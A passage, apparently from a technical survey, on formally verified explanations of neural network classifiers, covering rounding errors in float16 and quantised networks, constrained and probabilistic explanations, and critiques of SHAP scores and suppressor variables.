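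The program is conservative, since L usually overestimates how fast the lead changes near a particular input. Rounding errors can still exceed this margin. Murray found certified inputs with a differently classified input inside the certified distance, for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. In 32-bit arithmetic these distances were far too small to matter in practice, but in 16-bit formats, which many systems use to save memory and time, some were large enough to be meaningful.

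The number of binary digits explains the trend:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest relative error of one rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 53 | 0.00000000000001% |
| 32-bit | 24 | 0.000006% |
| float16 | 11 | 0.05% |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.4% |

Murray's corrected theory adds up the largest possible rounding error through all the layers and requires the lead to be larger by a corresponding amount. It also checks that no number in the computation grows too large for the format. The corrected certifier no longer accepts misleading cases like those above, and Murray found that it remained practical on the benchmark networks. The theory covers ReLU networks but not those with sigmoid or tanh, since computing these functions adds rounding errors of its own.

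Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs came from conversations with ChatGPT, and Claude Code turned them into about 9,000 lines of Rocq. Rocq checks each step regardless of who wrote it, but it can't check whether a theorem describes the intended computation, so Murray audited the definitions and main statements by hand.

### Explanations that reach the decision boundary

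Murray's result concerns robustness. The following application to explanations is an inference from it, but the example network makes it easy to test.

The "weak" interpolation option gave the explanation 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0, which extends right up to the boundary between the classes. Consider the input x1 = 1/1024, x2 = 2.5 and x3 = 2047/1024. The left side is 1/1024, so the explanation covers this input and guarantees class 1. Now let a program compute the network in float16 and round after each addition:

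| | Exact | float16, left to right | float16, x2 − x3 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 + 1/1024 | 2 | 2 |
| a2 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/1024 | 1/2 |
| o1 | 1/1024 | −1/256 | 0 |
| Class | 1 | 2 | 1, by the tie rule |

Between 2 and 4, float16 numbers are 1/512 apart. The program works from left to right, so it first computes −x1 + x2, which is 2.5 − 1/1024. This lies halfway between two float16 numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 2.5. The effect of x1 is lost, so a2 comes out too large and the program returns class 2 for an input that provably has class 1. If the program subtracts x3 from x2 first, it returns class 1.

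How close an explanation comes to the boundary depends on its type. The table shows the smallest value of 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 among the inputs that each explanation covers:

| Explanation of class 1 at (1, 1, 3) | Smallest margin |
|---|---|
| 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 17 ("strong") | 17 |
| x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | 5 |
| x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | 4 |
| x1 ≥ 1/6 and x3 ≥ 3 | 0 |
| 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0 ("weak") | 0 |

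The interval explanation in the fourth row reaches the boundary because the search widened its range as far as possible. The numbers in an explanation also need careful rounding. Printing x1 ≥ 1/6 as x1 ≥ 0.166, for example, admits the input (0.166, 4, 3), where the margin is −0.004 and even exact arithmetic gives class 2. The bound has to be rounded towards the sample, to 0.167.

To make an explanation safe for the running program, one can require a margin larger than the worst rounding error. In float16, rounding can change a1 by at most 1/256 on this domain. It can change a2 by at most 1/512 wherever that unit is active. Since o1 contains a2 four times, the total error is at most 3/256, or just under 0.012. The two outputs are negatives of each other, so the lead of class 1 is twice the margin, and the last line of the query changes from o2 > o1 to

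```
o2 > o1 − 0.024
```

The solver now treats any input on which class 1 leads by less than 0.024 as a counterexample. The "weak" explanation becomes 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0.012, which holds for the float16 program in every order of addition. This removes about 0.02% of the cube's volume from the impact space. In bfloat16, the required margin is eight times as large and removes about 0.16%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the loss is negligible.

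Larger networks need larger margins. A standard worst-case bound on the error in a sum of n products is n times the largest relative rounding error, multiplied by the sum of the products' absolute values. For a unit with 784 pixel inputs, this is less than 0.005% of that sum in 32-bit arithmetic, but 38% in float16 if the program rounds after every step. The errors then pass through further layers. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst case, and the margin needed in float16 could leave very little of the impact space.

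The margin also leaves less slack for freeing features, so abductive explanations may become longer. If the sample's lead is smaller than the required margin, no explanation has this guarantee, even one that fixes every feature. This is reasonable, because rounding might already determine the class of such an input.

### Verifying the code

One can verify the program that performs the rounding instead of allowing for rounding separately. A software verifier analyses code, such as a network written in C, and can model the rounding of each operation. It can also take the order of the additions from the code.

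*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a property that floating-point arithmetic breaks. The activation function SoftSign divides x by 1 + |x|. Over the real numbers, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the program.

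Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the rest. About a fifth of the verdicts were wrong, so these verifiers also make errors, like the solvers discussed at the start of this section. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for C's standard mathematical functions, but supplying code for those functions helped little.

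The tools improved after an earlier version of the benchmark came out in 2023, and the current version is now part of the test set of the main software verification competition. For now, using the method to check individual functions and layers is more realistic than using it to check a whole classifier.

### Quantised networks

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of the problem. It stores every value as a whole number of equal steps, for example sixteenths. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Rounding happens only at known places, such as when the program rescales a product, and its maximum size is known. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks as a way to make verification sound for the running program.

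Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning they store their weights as small whole numbers with a scale factor. Quantising usually changes the weights. For example, rounding to the nearest 1/16 changes a weight of 0.3 to 5/16, or 0.3125. The quantised network computes a different function, so an explanation proved for the original network may not hold for it. To prove an explanation for the quantised network, the solver has to work on a formula with the quantised weights.

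The rounding steps can go into that formula too. If the program divides a sum s by 16 and rounds down to a whole number q, then

```
s/16 − 1 < q ≤ s/16
```

Linear real arithmetic can express these two inequalities but not the fact that q is a whole number. Leaving that fact out gives an over-approximation. Adding it makes the description exact but turns the query into a mixed-integer problem, so the solver has more cases to check.

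Fixed-point numbers also have a limited range. Suppose a program stores the values of the example network in sixteenths, using 8-bit numbers from −128 to 127. At (0, 4, 0), a2 is 4, which the program stores as 64. Multiplying by 4 gives 256, which wraps around to 0 in 8-bit arithmetic. Both outputs become 0, and the tie rule gives class 1, even though class 2 has a larger lead at this input than anywhere else in the cube. Even a large margin between the classes doesn't prevent this kind of error, so the proof must also show that every intermediate value fits its format. Programs usually add the products of 8-bit numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes this easier to prove.

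### Running the network the same way every time

A network can also keep using floating-point arithmetic if its program always adds in the same order, with the same precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues conclude that bound propagation would then be sound for the running program, provided the verifier follows exactly the same steps. This requires knowing every relevant detail of the hardware and software, and developers have to give up optimisations that change the order of addition. The proof applies only to that setup, so after a library update or a move to a different graphics card, someone has to confirm that the order and rounding are unchanged or run the verification again.

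## Should the guarantee cover inputs that never occur?

A proof that holds for the running program can still cover inputs that the program will never receive. An abductive explanation guarantees the class for every combination of values that the other features can take in the domain. If the domain gives each feature a separate range, these combinations include pregnant men and adults who weigh 3 kg. For an image classifier, almost all the inputs in the domain are noise.

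A single input that never occurs in practice can lengthen an explanation. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Fixing the values of some set of pixels may guarantee the answer "0" for every image of either digit. But if filling the other pixels with part of a cat changes the answer to "1", the set is not sufficient and the explanation needs more pixels.

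An explanation proved over the whole domain stays correct on any subset of it, by the transfer rule. Restricting the guarantee to a subset can make more explanations correct, including shorter ones, but their guarantee does not cover the inputs left out.

### Staying near the sample

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a distance-restricted explanation as a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the class for every input within distance ε of the sample. The deletion algorithm works as before, except that freed features can only move within that distance. Any complete robustness verifier can answer the queries if it allows some features to stay fixed.

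In the example network, the sample (1, 1, 3) has a margin of 17. If every feature may move by at most 1, the worst input is (0, 2, 2), where the margin is still 2. No input in this neighbourhood changes class, so the empty set is the only minimal explanation. Over the full domain, every minimal explanation has two features. Between these extremes, the explanations depend on ε:

| ε | Minimal explanations at (1, 1, 3) |
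|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set |
| 1.5 | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} |
| 2 | {x2}, {x3} |
| 2.5 | {x3}, {x1, x2} |
| 3 (full domain) | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} |

The smallest explanation can't get shorter as ε grows, because a set that suffices in a large neighbourhood also suffices in a small one. The number of explanations can rise or fall. Here it falls from three to two between ε = 1.5 and ε = 2, although Huang and Marques-Silva write that it never falls. Their proof shows only that if changing a set of features can alter the class at one ε, it can also do so at every larger ε.

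An empty explanation has no contrastive counterpart, a special case of the duality that *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) points out. An empty explanation shows that the prediction is robust at this radius, but it doesn't distinguish one feature from another. To learn which features matter, ε must be large enough to reach an input of another class. In the example, the smallest such ε is just above 1.22.

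The empty explanation at ε = 1 still covers a box that fills an eighth of the cube, whereas "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3" covers only a line segment. Part of that segment lies outside the box, so neither guarantee covers every input the other does.

The main reason for restricting the guarantee to inputs near the one being explained has been speed. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes the restriction as giving up global validity for local explanations that existing robustness tools can compute. Huang and Marques-Silva put the previous limit on network size at about 20 ReLUs. With the restriction, they explained predictions of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs, at radii of ε = 0.05 and 0.1. The larger radius took longer because the verifier had more space to search.

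Their plots show running times, not explanation length, and other published results rarely isolate the effect of ε on length. In the MNIST experiments of De Palma and colleagues described earlier, explanations were longer at larger ε, but the networks were also larger.

There is no standard way to choose ε. Huang and Marques-Silva say only that it depends on how much the explanation should cover or how robust the prediction should be. De Palma and colleagues use 0.25 for one MNIST image and 0.6 for a breast-cancer sample whose feature values lie between 0.2 and 1. The units matter too, since a distance of 1 means something different for height in metres than for weight in kilograms.

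A neighbourhood is also a poor approximation of the set of realistic inputs. Changing every pixel of a digit independently by up to 0.25 mostly produces speckled images that no scanner would make, while a digit shifted by one pixel usually lies outside the neighbourhood. Kolárik and colleagues, in their paper on neuron activations, list the restriction to a neighbourhood among the limitations of earlier methods. The term "abductive explanation" does not always reveal this restriction, since Boumazouza and colleagues use it for the distance-restricted kind, so readers have to check which guarantee a paper offers.

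### Ruling out impossible combinations

If people know which combinations of values can't occur, they can add that as a constraint to the query. Suppose that in the example x2 never exceeds x1 + 2. This excludes (0, 4, 3), the earlier counterexample to {x3} being an explanation. With x3 = 3, the margin is now at least 7, so {x3} is an explanation.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give a medical example. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "the patient takes A and does not take B" can be shortened to "the patient takes A". They also prove that every explanation found without the constraint contains or equals one that is correct under the constraint.

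The gain depends on how the program treats impossible inputs. Gorji and Rubin never count them as counterexamples. If the program assigns them to the other class instead, the explanation has to exclude every one of them. For one head-injury patient, Gorji and Rubin's approach gave an explanation with three conditions, while assigning impossible inputs to the other class gave one that listed the value of every variable.

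Some constraints follow from definitions or rules, such as course prerequisites, the rules of a game or the one-hot encoding of a category. Others have to come from data. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) treat each feature in turn as the class to predict and search for short if-then rules that hold without exception in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married".

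They tested the rules on several types of classifier, including binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for these networks:

| Dataset | Abductive, without rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
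| Compas (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Lending | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

Contrastive explanations get longer because the rules forbid some of the changes they relied on. Changing "married" to "single" may flip a prediction, but a husband cannot be single, so the relationship feature has to change as well.

Which inputs the guarantee covers also affects how other methods score. Yu and colleagues tested whether the features picked by SHAP and Anchors force the binarised networks' predictions. Adding the rules raised the share of explanations that passed from 59% to 95% for SHAP and from 7% to 70% for Anchors.

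### When the constraint comes from data

Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with a small income classifier that predicts a high income for anyone married and a low income for any other man not recorded as a husband. For a separated man listed as "not in family", the explanation must include his marital status, relationship and sex. If a rule states that every man listed as "not in family" is separated, the explanation can omit his marital status.

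That rule fits the six people in the example table. But a married man who lives apart from his wife might also be listed as "not in family", and the classifier would predict a high income for him, even though the shortened explanation guarantees a low one. The proof is correct, but it only shows that the prediction follows if the rule holds.

Yu and colleagues extracted about 2,000 rules per dataset, and on held-out data the rules were right for more than 99% of records on average. Even so, if each of 2,000 rules fails for 1% of records, the average record breaks 20 of them. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual records, but an explanation could be especially important for the people those records describe.

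An explanation usually depends on only some of the rules. Yu and colleagues therefore try removing each rule in turn and keep it only if the proof fails without it. The rules they keep can be printed next to the explanation, so that a user who doubts one of them can reject the explanation.

### Explanations that name the wrong feature

Even a true constraint can produce a misleading explanation. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that uses only the yes-or-no feature f1 and predicts class 1 when f1 = 0. Suppose f2 = 0 never occurs with f1 = 1. Then f2 = 0 guarantees class 1, so it counts as an explanation even though the classifier does not use f2.

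Yu and colleagues give an even stranger example. A classifier returns 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, and we know that whenever c is 0, both a and b are 1. With this constraint, "c = 0" is a minimal explanation of class 1 for the input (1, 1, 0), even though c = 0 counts against that class.

Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. Suppose a classifier uses only the last of 21 binary features, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are 1. If every feature is 1, the last feature alone is a minimal explanation, but so is any set of ten of the other twenty, which adds 184,756 explanations.

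To fix this, Cooper and Amgoud discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the first example, f1 = 0 covers every possible input that f2 = 0 covers, plus one more, so only f1 = 0 remains. In the last example, only the explanation with the final feature remains. However, testing whether an explanation survives is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Π₂ᵖ consists of the complements of the problems in Σ₂ᵖ, the class that contains the search for a smallest explanation.

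A guarantee that covers only the inputs in a dataset takes much less computation. With m inputs and n features, finding a minimal explanation takes time at most proportional to m·n², even if the classifier is a black box. But the explanation may be wrong for inputs outside the dataset. For example, given a dataset of mice and eagles, one might explain "mammal" by "milks its young" and "not a mammal" by "lays eggs". A platypus does both, so at least one of the explanations is false.

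### Using a detector for realistic inputs

No one can write down a formula for all realistic images of a 0 or a 1. Amir and colleagues therefore assume a second classifier, a detector that accepts realistic inputs and rejects the rest. A set of features is an explanation if every accepted input that matches the sample on those features gets the same class as the sample. If the detector is a ReLU network, linear arithmetic can express it, and the query includes both networks.

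The detector can make a simple classifier hard to explain. This table gives the complexity of deciding whether an explanation with at most k features exists:

| Classifier | Without a detector | With a neural network as detector |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

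In the first two rows, the classifier adds little difficulty because the solver has to reason about the detector anyway. For a linear classifier, it is easy to find the fewest features whose change alters the class, but adding even a linear detector makes the problem NP-hard. For neural networks, adding a detector doesn't change the complexity class, because one larger network can combine the classifier and the detector, but the solver has more ReLUs to handle.

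The guarantee depends on the detector's accuracy, and Amir and colleagues stress that detecting unrealistic inputs is difficult in both theory and practice. If the detector accepts noise, the explanation may keep unnecessary features. If it rejects a realistic image, the guarantee excludes that image without warning. The solver also searches specifically for inputs that fool both networks, so a detector that works well on ordinary test images may do worse on the inputs the solver finds.

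### Allowing a share of exceptions

Another response to a single odd counterexample is to tolerate it. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set S of features δ-relevant if

```
P( class of y = class of x  |  y agrees with x on S )  ≥  δ
```

Here x is the sample and y is a random input whose yes-or-no features are drawn independently, with both values equally likely. If δ is 1, the definition reduces to that of a sufficient set of features.

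For the example network, one can draw each feature uniformly from 0 to 4 instead. The probability of class 1 is then a ratio of lengths, areas or volumes:

| Features fixed at (1, 1, 3) | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 91.1% |
| x1 | 84.4% |
| x2 | 98.3% |
| x3 | 99.9% |
| any two | 100% |

Fixing x1 lowers the probability of class 1, because high values of x1 favour class 1 and the sample's value of 1 is below the average of 2. With δ = 0.9, the empty set qualifies, {x1} does not, and {x1, x2} does.

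This breaks the deletion algorithm, which relies on a sufficient set staying sufficient when features are added. Suppose the algorithm visits x2, x3 and x1 in that order with δ = 0.9. It frees x2, keeps x3 because x1 alone gives only 84.4%, and then frees x1. The result is {x3}, although the empty set is also sufficient. A second pass fixes this example, but in other cases no single feature can be removed even though two can be removed together. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call a sufficient set locally minimal if no single feature can be removed, and subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient.

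The probabilities are also hard to compute. An SMT solver decides whether a counterexample exists, but checking this definition requires measuring how common counterexamples are. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for any δ in [1/2, 1), deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. The NP part corresponds to guessing the set, and the PP part to checking whether enough of the possible inputs keep the class.

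Sampling makes the second part easier. About 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. Wäldchen and colleagues formalise this by letting the algorithm give either answer when the probability is slightly below δ. But finding a small set of features remains hard. The full set of d features can be up to d times as large as the smallest set that works, and Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP.

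Izza and colleagues got better results by restricting the type of classifier. For decision trees, they found locally minimal sets in polynomial time, because the probability of each path is easy to calculate. In their experiments, these sets were usually subset-minimal too. They also covered naive Bayes classifiers and several kinds of decision diagram, but not neural networks. Huang and Marques-Silva think practical methods for probabilistic explanations are unlikely to scale to deep networks.

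The assumed distribution matters more than the exact value of δ. If every pixel is random and independent, nearly all the probability falls on noise, so the definition gives unrealistic images more influence than realistic ones. A realistic distribution would avoid this, but the guarantee would then depend on an estimate of that distribution.

In the example, fixing x3 = 3 gives class 1 with a probability of 99.9% if the other features are uniform. But if actual inputs with x3 = 3 always have x1 below 0.1 and x2 above 3.9, that probability is zero, because they all get class 2. Even when the assumed distribution is correct, the exceptions may all belong to one small group of patients.

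### The case for the full domain

A guarantee that holds for every input in the domain also holds under every distribution on that domain. It does not require an estimate of which inputs are likely, and it stays valid if, for example, a hospital using the classifier starts treating a different population.

Inputs unlike the training data do occur, and an input that supposedly never occurs has often just not been recorded yet. A nurse may type a weight into the field for height, a sensor may fail, or an attacker may construct an image that no camera would produce.

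Using the full domain also shows more clearly which features the classifier uses. If a classifier ignores a feature, no minimal explanation over the full domain contains it, because freeing that feature can't change the class. Under constraints, a minimal explanation can contain an ignored feature, as happened with f2. Constraints that link a patient's sex to other features can therefore mislead someone checking whether a network relies on sex.

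Even the full domain is a choice, because Kolárik and colleagues take its limits from the training data, and those limits exclude some inputs that could arrive. But a program can check the limits before it runs the network and refuse any input outside them. It can enforce a constraint the same way, for example by rejecting a record that lists a man as pregnant. The shorter explanation then holds for every input the program accepts, whether or not the constraint is true of the world. The program can't check a probability this way, because it can't tell from a single input which distribution that input came from.

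## What does a correct explanation tell a person about the model?

Suppose a solver has proved, and a checker has confirmed, that "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3" is an explanation of class 1 for the example network at (1, 1, 3). A reader then knows that every allowed input with those two values gets class 1. If the explanation is also minimal, neither value guarantees class 1 on its own.

Wang and colleagues distinguish "if only" statements, about changes that would flip a decision, from "even if" statements, about changes that would not. An abductive explanation is an "even if" statement about the features it leaves out, such as "even if x2 had any other allowed value, the class would still be 1." Someone who reads it as "class 1 because of x1 and x3" may draw conclusions that don't follow.

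### Features that the explanation leaves out

The feature x2 can change the network's prediction even though the minimal explanation {x1, x3} omits it. When x1 = 0 and x3 = 3, the network predicts class 1 at x2 = 1 and class 2 at x2 = 4. The prediction that {x1, x3} explains also has two other minimal explanations, {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}. Each feature is missing from exactly one of the three, so if being missing from an explanation made a feature irrelevant, all three features would be irrelevant.

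Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature irrelevant only if no minimal explanation of the prediction contains it. A single explanation can't establish that, and irrelevance concerns only one sample point. At (1, 4, 3), the margin 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 is 5. The feature x2 already has the value that counts most against class 1, so letting it vary can't lower the margin. The only minimal explanation is {x1, x3}, which makes x2 irrelevant by this definition. The guarantee doesn't need an irrelevant feature, but the network may still give that feature a lot of weight.

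An input outside the explanation can still get the same class. For example, the input (4, 1, 0) has neither x1 = 1 nor x3 = 3, but it gets class 1 with a margin of 20.

### Causes

A common test of whether something caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have been different without it. At (1, 1, 3), lowering x1 to 0 leaves a margin of 11, and lowering x3 to 0 leaves a margin of 2. The class stays the same in both cases, so neither feature passes the test alone, but lowering both to 0 gives class 2. Contrastive explanations are the right kind to use for this test.

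A feature value in an explanation can count against the predicted class. The sample's low x1 counts against class 1, and the explanation includes x1 = 1 only because x1 could fall to 0 if left free. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network chose class 1 because x1 is low. The interval version, x1 ≥ 1, avoids this misreading.

### The inside of the network, the true class and later versions

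Explanations describe only inputs and classes, so they can't distinguish two networks that classify every input alike. For example, a network with no hidden units that computes o1 = 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 and o2 = 0 gives every input in the cube the same class as the example network. The two therefore have the same explanations, even though only the example network has a unit that compares x2 with x1 + x3. Interpolation starts from a proof about the units, but the formula it returns is true of both networks. Checking a claim about a network's internal computation requires a separate query about its hidden units.

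A correct explanation also doesn't show that the prediction is right, because the query doesn't include the true class. Suppose an input's true class is 1 exactly when x2 ≤ x3. The network then correctly assigns (1, 1, 3) to class 1. But the explanation "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3" also covers (1, 4, 3), whose true class is 2, so the proof guarantees that the network wrongly assigns that input to class 1.

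Retraining can make an explanation false. Suppose it changes the two output weights of the second unit from −4 and 4 to −4.1 and 4.1. At (0, 2.5, 2), a1 is 2 and a2 is 0.5, so o1 is now −0.05 and the class is 2. That input satisfies the explanation that reached the class boundary, 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0, so that explanation no longer holds. The explanation "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3" still holds because it keeps the second unit inactive for every x2. A reader can't tell from the formulas alone which explanation will still hold, so someone has to run the query again with the new weights.

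### The dispute over SHAP

One minimal explanation doesn't show which features matter, so one alternative is to score each feature. SHAP, the best-known scoring method, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the value of a set of features is the model's average output when those features keep their sample values and the others vary. A feature's score is the average change in value when it joins the features before it, taken over all orderings of the features.

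Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small model for which this goes wrong. It has two yes-or-no features. If x1 = 1, the output is 1. If x1 = 0, the output is −0.5 when x2 = 0 and 1.5 when x2 = 1. The sample is (1, 1), and the average outputs are:

| Features fixed at (1, 1) | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| x1 | 1 |
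| x2 | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

The score of x1 is 0 because the average rises by 0.25 if x1 joins first and falls by 0.25 if it joins second. The score of x2 is 0.25 because the average rises by 0.5 if x2 joins first and doesn't change if it joins second. But x1 = 1 determines the output whatever x2 is, and x2 appears in no minimal explanation.

This model outputs numbers, but the same thing happens with classifiers. Marques-Silva and Huang give an example of a classifier with four yes-or-no features. It returns class 1 if x1 = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and class 0 otherwise. If all four features are 0, the class is 0 and the only minimal explanation is {x2, x3, x4}, so x1 is irrelevant. But x1 has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, at 0.172, while the other three features get −0.120 each.

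Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one on at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranks first on at least one input. The problem is less common for a single prediction, because each function has 16 inputs and one is enough for the function to be counted. The paper's counts work out to about 10% and 0.16% of all function-input pairs.

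Larger models can also produce misleading rankings of this kind. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with such rankings exist for any number of yes-or-no features, and Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models with the same fault.

### What defenders can reply

One reply is that Shapley values and minimal explanations measure different things. In the four-feature classifier, 3 of the 16 inputs get class 1, and all 3 are among the 8 inputs with x1 = 0. Fixing x1 = 0 therefore doubles the average output. The Shapley value of x1 reflects something true about the classifier, even though fixing x1 = 0 doesn't help guarantee class 0.

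The critics raise this objection themselves. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that, under any sensible interpretation of the scores, a feature of paramount importance could not score 0. It also quotes an early justification of the method, according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

The counterexamples are consistent with that rule. In the two-feature model, x2 influences the output when x1 = 0, so the rule doesn't require its score to be 0. The rule also allows an influential feature to have a score of 0. The counterexamples do refute a common interpretation of the scores, that a larger score means the prediction depends more on that feature.

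The other reply appeals to SHAP's record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence that cites SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and its contribution to discoveries in science, engineering and business. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour. A good record is some evidence that the scores often point to something useful, but a user can't tell from it whether a particular score is misleading. The argument is still going on. In a July 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) called rigorous explanation with LIME, SHAP or Anchors a myth.

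### Corrected scores

The critics no longer reject Shapley values altogether. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanations fundamentally flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value assigned to each set of features. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé argue that Shapley values still have a place in explainable AI. In the corrected version, a set has value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores 0 exactly when no minimal explanation contains it.

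For the example network at (1, 1, 3), one can compute both scores by hand. The middle column counts class 1 as 1 and class 2 as 0, and lets free features vary uniformly over the domain:

| Feature | Score from averages | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | −0.019 | 1/3 |
| x2 | 0.050 | 1/3 |
| x3 | 0.058 | 1/3 |

The score for x1 in the middle column is negative because 1 is a low value for that feature. The corrected scores are equal because any two of the features suffice and no single one does. At (3, 1, 1), where either x1 alone or x2 and x3 together suffice, the corrected scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

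The corrected score also loses information. Fixing only x3 = 3 comes much closer to guaranteeing class 1 than fixing only x1 = 1, but both sets have value 0 because each allows at least one counterexample.

Létoffé and colleagues also describe nuSHAP, a tool that estimates corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it uses only a finite collection of inputs to test whether a set of features suffices, so its scores carry no guarantee for the whole domain. They compare its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and concentrates on the top five features. The average similarity was 0 for a convolutional network on MNIST and 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is hard to reconcile with the iris result. Disagreement between the tools shows that they measure different things,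 and a user still has to decide which one answers their question.

### Features unrelated to the thing predicted

Marques-Silva and colleagues judge scores by whether they fit the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that an explanation can fit the model and still highlight features unrelated to the thing the model predicts.

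They describe a target y and two features. One feature, x2, is unrelated to y, and the other is x1 = y − x2. The best model adds x1 and x2, which recovers y exactly. To turn this into a classifier, let y be 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, let x2 lie between −3 and 3, and let x1 lie between −4 and 4. The classifier predicts "sick" if x1 + x2 ≥ 0.

A sick patient has x1 = −1 and x2 = 2. If only x1 is fixed, x2 could be −3, and the classifier would output "healthy". If only x2 is fixed, x1 could be −4, with the same result. The only minimal explanation therefore contains both features. This explanation is provably correct, even though x2 is statistically independent of the disease. Ruling out impossible inputs doesn't remove x2 from the explanation, because a healthy patient can have x1 = −1 and x2 = 0.

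Such a feature is called a suppressor. It improves predictions by helping the model remove noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model needs the patient's age to determine whether the pressure is unusual.

A suppressor can have a large weight. In their other example, the two features have correlated noise, and only x1 depends on the target. With their illustrative noise variances (0.8 and 0.5) and a correlation of 0.8, their formula gives the unrelated feature a weight about as large as x1's, with the opposite sign.

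Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for how popular methods behave in a case like this, and most gave the suppressor some importance. The list in Haufe and colleagues' paper includes LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. They did not analyse explanations from solvers, but the small classifier above shows that these also give a suppressor some importance.

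*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns that a doctor who sees a feature known to be unrelated to the disease in an explanation may wrongly conclude that the model is untrustworthy. Another doctor might wrongly conclude that age causes the disease. The same problem arises with protected attributes. If an explanation of a hiring decision includes the applicant's sex, the model may be discriminating, or it may be using sex to remove a distortion from another feature.

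Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for methods used to check models, make discoveries or choose interventions: a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Minimal explanations fail this requirement. This is acceptable if the question is what the model will do, since a wrong entry for x2 can change the output. It is a problem if someone wants to find risk factors or choose a treatment, because changing a symptom may change the prediction without affecting the disease that caused the symptom.

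Some researchers argue that the problem of explaining a model should be defined formally before anyone designs a method to solve it. Solver-based explanations do have a formal definition of correctness, but it covers only the model. If a network predicts a disease, for example, no query about the network can reveal how the features and the disease are related in patients.

### Making a general explanation readable

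A person also has to be able to read the explanation, which is hardest with the long formulas from interpolation. Kolárik and colleagues say that readability and generality often conflict, and suggest pictures of two or three features at a time as one way around the problem.

A slice keeps all the other features at their sample values, while a projection lets them take any values that make the explanation true. For an explanation in the form of a box, the two pictures are the same. For a slanted region they can differ a lot, as the explanation 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0 shows when one draws it in the plane of x1 and x3:

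| Picture | Condition shown | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
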